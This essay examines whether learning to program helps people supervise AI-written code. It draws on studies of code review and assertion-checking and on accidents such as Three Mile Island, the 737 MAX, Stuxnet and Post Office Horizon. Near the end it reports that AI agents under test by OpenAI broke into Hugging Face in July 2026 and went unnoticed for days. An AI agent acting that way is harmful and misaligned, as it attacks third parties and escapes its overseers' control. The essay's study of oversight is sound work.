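The program runs without an error. For invoices of £120, £80, £120 and £300, it returns £500. This total is correct if the second £120 invoice is a copy of the first. If the supplier made two deliveries at the same price, the firm owes £620. The program uses only the amounts, and Python's "set" discards repeated values.

The clerk can check the program's inputs and outputs without reading the code. If she tries £100, £200 and £300, she gets the correct total, £600, and may conclude that the program works. A month of real invoices would be more likely to include two separate bills for the same amount, but to know the right total she would have to add up the whole month herself, which is the job she wanted to avoid. To catch the fault without doing that, she has to think of trying two different invoices for the same amount. Someone who reads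 Python can see "set" in the third line and ask what counts as a duplicate. It takes knowledge of invoices to answer that a duplicate is a repeated invoice number.

If learning to program helps people supervise AI at all, it should help them check AI-written code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) compares this with a milder result from Sandoval and colleagues, whose participants introduced only 10% more security bugs when they used AI suggestions. Beginners were a particular concern, and *The Widening Gap* (Prather and colleagues, 2024) considers both the benefits and the harms for them. The assistants in the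 early security experiments are now obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to current tools, but later experiments also found misplaced confidence.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

People usually learn to check code by writing it and making mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn this skill when an AI system helps with the work.

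They recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Over half had been coding for at least seven years. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code.

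The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme produced the research, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all 26 of its members completed both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 in the other group.

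The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill that a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned from resolving them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

Recordings of the participants' screens showed six ways of using the assistant.

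| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
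| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations therefore learned about as much as people who had no AI. But they chose to work that way, and they may have been more able or more curious from the start. With two to seven people in each row, one unusual person could change an average a lot.

*Repair as Representational Work* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which using a code generator did not reduce how much 69 learners aged 10 to 17 learned. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of working with Trio.

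In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite a stricter warning. An employer who followed Bainbridge's advice to keep people in practice by hand might have trouble enforcing it.

### Looking for planted faults

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to find faults in finished programs, a task that was not part of Shen and Tamkin's trial, which measured what people learned. Each participant first wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. They did not know that they would later search for faults. The experimenter then planted four faults in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version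 of the third, for example by changing a plus to a minus or a number by one.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimated that finding each fault took 32.5 seconds in handwritten code, 41.6 seconds in code written with AI, and 87.2 seconds in unseen code. The difference between the first two was only just statistically significant.

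The experiment also gives the most direct evidence that programming skill helps. Each extra point on a five-point self-rating of skill was associated with 37% less time per fault. Among people who rated their skill equally, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time. These are correlations, so something else, such as general reasoning ability, could account for part of the advantage of more skilled programmers.

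Using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing and added about 30 seconds of searching. That is worthwhile for a program this short, but it might not be for a system of many thousands of lines, where people spend far more time understanding code than typing it.

The faults in this experiment were also easier to find, in one respect, than an AI system's own mistakes, because the experimenter put them into correct programs and people could remember how the code used to look. They credited memory for 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code and 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code. When an AI system's code uses the wrong definition of "duplicate" from the start, the clerk has no correct version to remember.

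More experienced programmers may also be more critical of AI explanations. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), people with three years' programming experience rated an AI system's explanations of faults lower than people with one year did on all five qualities they judged, though the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) measured success at repairing programs and found that novices did much better with AI help, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Novices may therefore benefit most from an assistant while being least able to tell when it is wrong.

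### People who do not read the code

Many people who now use AI to write programs never look at the code. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no background in software who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had the AI produce the app, tested it and had the AI fix the bugs. The study presents this as proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, even though the tool still makes significant mistakes. She did succeed, and her knowledge of school trips must have helped her test the app. But she could have the AI fix only the bugs she noticed, and a single case without an independent inspection doesn't show how many remained.

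In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed eight AI analyses of a television company's sales to ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. The researchers knew where many of the flaws in the analyses were. Participants read a plain-language account of what the AI's code had done, which the researchers had checked against the code. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the researchers offered a bonus to the three best performers.

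Even so, participants didn't reliably catch any of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most of these marketing people didn't object.

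A person can spot either mistake without knowing any programming. The second mistake casts doubt on the view that people who know the work can check an AI system without knowing anything else, because these people knew the work and failed to apply it. The technical language confused some of them. One manager argued that the AI should use more of the data for testing its model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

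Virk and Liu then tried a different presentation on 18 more people. When the account of the pricing analysis appeared as separate numbered steps, eight out of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four out of nine did, although on some other tasks people found more flaws when they saw the alternatives. A clearer account of the AI's steps, which takes no training to use, helped at least with an obvious flaw. The surveys included no programmers, so they did not measure how many of the flaws a programmer would have caught.

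People who can't read code often judge it by whether it runs. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports earlier findings that non-experts may assume a program is correct if it produces no error message. The clerk's five lines would always pass that test. The paper also reports that people at all levels of experience recognise the risks of AI-written code but don't consistently check it more carefully.

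### Professional reviewers and three times the work

A professional developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

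The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 submitted changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Part of that rise came from company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

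The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

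The volume of unreviewed code grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also rose. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number of changes that no person reviewed went from 11 to about 99. The number that drew a written comment from a reviewer also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more checking than before, but the number of changes had grown faster.

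The available measures of quality did not get worse. Reverts, which undo a change that has already been merged, fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Hao He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

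The reverts fit several explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught as much as people used to, or the human reviews may never have prevented many reverts. The AI-written changes may also have been good enough to need less checking, or the damage may take longer than a few months to appear. Whichever explanation is right, the company had people who could read code, but they didn't have time to review every change, and skilled reviewers can't catch faults in changes they don't open.

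Open-source projects, which publish their code, show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers AI-related projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from people with little stake in a project got through faster than those from its core members.

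Developers describe their own habits as more careful. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes experienced developers who plan the work and review the AI's output meticulously, and cites another study in which 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. These accounts could be true even where reviewers approve changes silently. A reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong, and developers may read their own AI-written code before anyone else sees it.

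### Deciding what counts as correct

Tests, type checkers and a second AI system could perhaps check the code without anyone reading it. They can run repeatedly at little expense and would catch many faults that people miss, but they would have more trouble with the clerk's five lines.

A type checker confirms that a program uses each kind of data properly, for example that it never tries to add a word to a number. The clerk's program adds numbers to numbers, so it passes. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. If the AI also writes the tests, it may well interpret "duplicate" in the same way and expect invoices of £100, £100 and £200 to come to £300, so the program passes again. A second AI system might well question the word "set", but it can't determine whether the supplier made two deliveries unless someone tells it or gives it the invoice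 numbers. If it makes the same assumption as the first, it will miss any resulting error.

Someone therefore has to say what the right answer is. One proposal is for the AI to write its interpretation of the program's job as an assertion, a line of code that must be true whenever the program gives an answer. A programmer could then check one line instead of hundreds. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can do this. They showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct.

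The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 on a scale that went up to 5. In Goldman's terms, a programmer's approval carries a weight of

0.74 / 0.51 ≈ 1.45

because these programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. A manager who began at even odds should be only 59% confident after hearing that a programmer had approved an assertion. If nine out of ten of the AI's assertions were correct to begin with, approval would raise her confidence from 90% to 93%.

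One of Kaufman and Murali's examples resembles the clerk's problem. A program must determine whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI's assertion compares only numbers that differ, so it skips pairs of identical entries, even though their distance is zero. A reader who checks the assertion phrase by phrase against the description may well accept it.

Plain-English explanations made no overall difference to the programmers' accuracy. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than good ones, and left people more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably produce fewer false assertions, but that would not make people better at spotting the ones that remained.

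Another drawback of tests is that passing them gives people a reason to stop examining the code. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants admitted to checking their AI-written code only superficially, and one described his approach as "tests pass, zap, done."

The clerk may have an advantage over the programmers because she can answer questions about particular cases without having to judge a general rule in Python. If a supplier has sent two separate invoices for £120, she knows how much the firm owes, and a programmer or an AI system can turn her answer into a test. But someone has to think of asking her. *Repair as Representational Work* discusses a related approach for spreadsheet users, in which the system translates its code back into predictable plain language so that they can see what it is about to do. Spreadsheet users can also judge the result directly by looking at it, which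 is seldom possible with a program spread over many files.

### From professional programmers to people who know the basics

Few of these participants resemble a clerk who has taken a short coding course. Shen and Tamkin required a year of Python, Oertel and colleagues required roughly a university course in Java, and the reviewers at Hao He's company were professionals. Virk and Liu's participants had no professional experience. None of the experiments compared how many errors non-programmers, beginners and experts caught in the same AI-written programs.

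The study closest to this topic is *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), which involved 100 students in Zurich. The students built small web applications by instructing an AI system and trying out the results, without seeing the code. They also took tests of introductory computer science, general reasoning and essay writing.

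Students who knew more computer science built better applications. The correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was still 0.28 after adjusting for general reasoning. Students who wrote better also built better applications (0.29), but this correlation was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. Results were slightly worse among students who used language models more often.

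These students had no code to read, so if their knowledge helped, it must have helped in some other way. It may have taught them to describe a program precisely, or to think of cases in which it might fail. That would be encouraging for people who can't see the code of the commercial AI products they use. But all 100 students had already taken an introductory course, so the study compares people who know more with people who know less, and can't show what the first few lessons add. The researchers also graded the finished applications but didn't count how many of the AI's mistakes each student caught.

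Results on professionals set a rough upper limit for beginners. If experienced Python programmers accept half of the false assertions they see, someone with a month of lessons is unlikely to do better, and a beginner has little hope of reviewing a system with a hundred files. The basics could be enough to check five lines of code. Someone who has learned about loops but has never seen "set" would at least notice the unfamiliar word and could ask the AI what it does. Anyone who handles invoices would see why it matters that "set" removes repeated amounts.

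A clerk could also get that far without learning to program, by spending the same hours learning to test programs with inputs likely to expose errors, such as two equal amounts, a refund, or an empty list. She could use this skill even on programs whose code she can't see. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of training, and whether school programming courses teach either skill well enough to last is a separate question.

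## Reports on malfunctions, intrusions and false records

In the experiments, the researchers usually knew where the faults were and gave participants what they needed to find them. Supervisors at work may have misleading gauges, no access to the records or only minutes to act, and their mistakes can kill people. Accident reports and court judgments describe these conditions in more detail than an experiment can, although each covers one set of events.

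### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying cooling water stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs water to carry it away. A relief valve had opened to reduce rising pressure in the cooling system. It should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. About half the core melted.

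President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. One of its best-known findings concerned a control panel light that showed whether the valve was being signaled to open, not whether it was open. The light went out when the signal stopped, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed.

They also misread the water level. No gauge measured the water in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank in the cooling system that normally holds water with steam above it. As long as the rest of the system is full of liquid, a high level in the tank means there is plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As water escaped, the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water.

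About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added around 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure is very hard to control without a cushion of steam. When they saw its water level rising, they turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had left the pumps running, the accident would have been relatively insignificant.

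The gauges showed the information the operators needed. At the reactor's normal pressure of roughly 2,150 pounds per square inch, water stays liquid up to about 650°F. Within about six minutes, the pressure had dropped to about 1,330 pounds per square inch, where water boils at 580°F, close to the temperature of the water in the pipes. An operator who compared the pressure and temperature readings with a table of boiling points would have known that the cooling system contained steam and that the level in the tank no longer showed how much water was in the reactor.

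Knowing a principle would have helped in this real case, unlike the invented physics in Kieras's experiment. The commission found the operators' training greatly deficient. The training had prepared them for normal running but paid too little attention to serious accidents, and even the senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to cope with such confusing readings. The manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure, so the operators had never practised for that combination.

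A better procedure could have prevented the accident too. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same maker. Derivan, the shift supervisor there, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. It began almost exactly as the later accident did, with a loss of water to the steam generators and a relief valve that stayed open. His crew also cut back the emergency water, and took about 20 minutes to recognise the leak and close a second valve to stop it. The delay did little harm because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power.

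After the incident at Davis-Besse, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. He wrote the memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but no new instructions followed. The accident is therefore a poor example of the unforeseen fault Bainbridge described, because a specialist had foreseen it. One sentence telling operators to keep the pumps running while the pressure was low would probably have been enough to prevent it.

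Other things made the diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the panel did not separate the important ones from the rest. One operator told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, which can mean the valve is open, but the operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main console, out of sight. According to one operator, the crew finally closed the second valve when a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it.

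The accident led to stricter rules for operators' licences, but American plants of this type also gained an instrument that shows how close the cooling water is to boiling. It combines the temperature and pressure readings, as Vicente and Rasmussen later recommended, so operators do not have to remember to compare them.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. The crash killed 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs whose software had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

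The software is called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some rare conditions these engines tend to raise the nose. MCAS was supposed to counter this by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor, on the side of the aircraft, to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly registered a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. When the pilot used the switches on the control column to raise the nose, MCAS stopped for five seconds and then started again.

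The Indonesian investigators' final report has 322 pages and lists 89 findings. Bellamy (2019), summarising it, describes a combination of a badly aligned sensor, failures in pilots' training and reporting, flaws in the design of MCAS, and poor oversight of its certification, part of which Boeing carried out itself. The most relevant finding here, quoted by the Phnom Penh Post, is that the "aircraft flight manual and flight crew training did not include information about MCAS", so the pilots could not have learned about it however carefully they studied.

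The two pilots noticed at once that something was wrong. The sensor was off by about 21 degrees, so their speed and height readings disagreed, and the captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall that was not happening. The captain countered the aircraft's downward movements more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered them less strongly and lost control of the aircraft. According to the report, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the malfunction led to events "which the flight crew did not understand or know how to resolve".

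A pilot with a simple device model of MCAS might have understood the downward movements. MCAS operated only when the flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed, were up. The flight recorder showed that the movements stopped when the crew extended the flaps and began again when they retracted them. To someone who knew about MCAS, this would have pointed to the cause and suggested leaving the flaps extended, but the pilots had no reason to connect the flaps with the movements.

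They might have survived without that knowledge. The same aircraft had shown the same fault the night before, on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. That crew had never heard of MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit, they turned off the tail's electric motor with two switches meant for any uncontrolled movement of the tail, and flew on by adjusting the tail with a hand wheel. The captain's report to the maintenance staff mentioned only some of the warnings and left out the shaking control column and the use of the switches, so the staff did not find the miscalibrated sensor and the next crew did not learn what had worked.

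Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about safety, worries that blaming the aircraft's design will obscure the need for better pilot training. The earlier flight gives him some support, since ordinary procedural knowledge was enough to save it. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing also relied on pilots, following official guidance in expecting them to respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The Indonesian report called the assumptions about crew response incorrect and found that Boeing had not examined the effect of MCAS repeatedly activating in error. The Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) similarly attributes the crash partly to the failure to tell pilots how to respond quickly.

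The Ethiopian crew had more information. In November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and telling crews to use the two switches. The American regulator ordered airlines to add the procedure to their flight manuals, and Ethiopian Airlines passed the bulletin to its pilots. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer called for the switches about half a minute after MCAS first activated, and the crew turned off the motor.

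By then the nose was too low and the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at take-off power. At that speed, air pressure on the tail can make the hand wheel extremely hard to turn, and the first officer reported that it was not working. The crew apparently switched the electric motor back on to raise the nose, but gave only two short commands before MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed less than four minutes after the first activation.

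Boeing's bulletin had said that pilots could use the motor to relieve the forces on the control column before turning it off. If the crew had raised the nose before turning off the motor and had reduced power, they might have regained control. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's handling of the aircraft, which they thought had contributed to the crash. Even if they were right, the pilots had to remember a detail from a bulletin while the column shook and warnings sounded. Simulator practice would have prepared them better than more reading, and a design that compared two sensors would have prevented the emergency. Boeing later changed MCAS to use both sensors and to activate only once each time they indicated a steep climb.

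### Stuxnet

The instruments at Three Mile Island and on the 737 MAX misled people by accident, but at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, somebody falsified the readings deliberately. A malicious program called Stuxnet damaged some of the plant's centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate different forms of uranium, while sending the control room readings that looked normal. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have been responsible.

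The operators presumably knew that machines were breaking, since staff had to remove them, but centrifuges of that design often failed anyway. Iran has not published an investigation, so nobody outside the country can say what the staff suspected. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner argued that the attackers wanted failures that looked like poor engineering, and that the plant's engineers might have begun to doubt their own competence.

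To discover that the figures on their screens were false, the operators needed a measurement that did not pass through the infected equipment, such as one from a separate vibration sensor, and a reason to compare it with the screen. More knowledge of centrifuges would not have exposed the false figures, and programming skills would have helped little, because Stuxnet also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controllers' programs through the usual software. Thompson had warned of this problem in his lecture on compilers.

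In June 2010 Sergey Ulasen and his colleagues at VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Minsk, found Stuxnet while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. They were experts in taking apart malicious programs, and they recognised that this one spread in a way nobody had seen before. They did not know its purpose, which was to damage centrifuges.

That took several more months and other kinds of expertise. Analysts at the American security company Symantec worked out much of how the program operated, but they knew little about industrial machinery. Langner's team in Hamburg knew Siemens controllers, and concluded in September 2010 that Stuxnet was aimed at one particular installation. In November, with advice from a Dutch specialist in industrial networks, Symantec's analysts found that the program interfered with devices that control the speed of motors. Nuclear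 analysts compared the numbers in the program with what international inspectors had reported about Natanz, and found that the numbers matched the layout of the centrifuges there.

No training course could have given a plant operator all of that. The discovery supports delegating software inspection to specialists, but it also shows how slowly specialists can find a problem when nobody knows to look for it. Symantec later traced an early version of Stuxnet to 2007, at least two and a half years before Ulasen's team examined the malware. The team found it only because some computers were restarting for no obvious reason.

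### Post Office Horizon

Britain's subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its post offices, noticed faults in the Horizon computer system very early. From 1999 the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu maintained. At the end of a trading period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and compared it with the total on the screen. In many branches Horizon's total was higher, sometimes by thousands of pounds, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

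Anyone who has read the clerk's five-line program for removing duplicates would recognise one fault in Horizon, which created them. In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. When the screen did not respond properly, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records therefore showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 occurrences of the same problem at 88 branches over the previous five years.

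The Dalmellington fault was easy to recognise because the same sum appeared several times on the receipts. Other faults left no such trace. In *Bates v Post Office*, a High Court case brought by 555 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times. He found that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to the faults, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records without the subpostmaster knowing.

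Alan Bates, who led the case, was better prepared than most because he had worked with computerised tills before. When Horizon showed a shortfall of about £6,000 at his branch in Wales in 2000, he traced most of it to duplicate entries. He told the Post Office that he could not explain the rest without better access to the data, and refused to pay. The Post Office eventually dropped its demand for that money. His knowledge helped him avoid paying for a false shortfall, which many others did not manage, but he still lost his business when the Post Office ended his contract in 2003.

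Others suspected the computer but could not prove it. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He represented himself, lost in 2007, and had to pay legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. Seema Misra's lawyers had a computer expert, Charles McLachlan, at her trial for theft in 2010. He asked repeatedly but did not get the records he needed to test whether Horizon had caused the shortfalls. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

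McLachlan had far more technical knowledge than any coding course would give a subpostmaster, but he still could not show how the money had gone missing. Fujitsu had detailed records of every transaction, which the Post Office could request but subpostmasters could not. A subpostmaster who understood the software perfectly could have suggested ways it might fail, but without those records she could not have shown that it had failed at her branch.

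People with that access knew about some of the faults. Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports his conclusion that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original system could make errors, and that some employees knew of faults in its successor. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* quotes his finding that the organisations "maintained a fiction" that the data was accurate.

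The volume deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Courts convicted about 1,000 people in the period it covers, and Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people's suicides were connected with Horizon. A more substantial report was still to come at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard that tracks the inquiry's recommendations. The dashboard launched in March 2026, and officials have updated it since. Parliament passed an act in 2024 to clear people convicted on Horizon evidence, and The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports 611 convictions quashed under it.

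A change in English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an ‘outcome’* reports that the Post Office emphatically supported the change.

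The old rule required prosecutors to produce evidence even about computers that nobody had reason to doubt. But the new one depends on what the operator can see. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* summarises criticism by Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented subpostmasters. He argues that the reform wrongly assumed that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that most result from what the operator types. If both were true, an honest subpostmaster would usually have been able to point out the error. In practice, the presumption required her to produce evidence from a system whose records the prosecution controlled.

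In January 2025 the government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), asked for views on changing the rule. In September 2026 its web page still described it as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that ministers had not yet published a decision. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the current rule and the earlier 1984 rule are outdated, because police and courts now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilistic. Such a system could be "working properly" and still identify the wrong suspect.

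### Knowledge, access, time and authority

The supervisors in these cases may not have known how to interpret what they saw, or may not have had access to the reading or record that mattered. Some had too little time to work out what to do, and others had no authority to stop the system or make anyone investigate.

| | Knowledge | Access | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Did not recognise that the water was boiling | No gauge for the valve's position or the reactor's water level | Over two hours | Could operate the valves and pumps |
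| Lion Air 610 | Had never heard of MCAS | No warning that the sensors disagreed | Minutes | Could turn the motor off |
| Ethiopian 302 | Knew of the fault and the switches | Much the same as on Lion Air 610 | Under four minutes from the first activation | Could turn the motor off |
| Stuxnet | Did not know of the malware | Saw false readings | Months or longer | Unknown |
| Horizon | Many suspected the computer | No access to the full records | Years | Could not make the Post Office investigate |

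Supplying only one of the things the table shows as missing might have changed the outcome of some of these accidents. If the operators at Three Mile Island had understood the readings, they would probably have saved the reactor with the instruments they had. Better instruments might also have been enough, without any change in training. A short explanation of MCAS would have given the Lion Air pilots a better chance, but the Ethiopian crash shows that pilots can have the relevant information and still lose control.

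More knowledge alone would have made little difference at Natanz while the readings were false. It would have helped a few subpostmasters, such as Bates, but most needed access to the records and somebody who was obliged to listen. Access without authority would not have been enough, because they could have shown the Post Office a fault and still received a demand for money.

The supervisors in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 had expert knowledge and access to their own systems. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

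The table also includes two meanings of "more time". The Ethiopian pilots needed more seconds, which only a different design or a faster automatic response could have given them, while OpenAI's staff needed to notice sooner. A lesson on how the agents worked would not have led to an earlier discovery unless it prompted somebody to look at the right records during those three days.

Nearly all the missing knowledge in these cases was about the particular system involved. The reactor operators needed to know what a high water level meant when the pressure was low, and the pilots needed to know that MCAS existed and when it activated. None of them needed to read code. Horizon comes closest to supporting coding lessons, because people familiar with software might have suspected a duplicate entry sooner. But Castleton suspected the computer without that training, and the Post Office did not believe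 him.

### Hindsight and the faults that people caught

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. Similarly, the hot pipe at Three Mile Island looks like clear evidence of an open valve to anyone who knows that the valve was open, but the operators had been seeing high temperatures there for some time.

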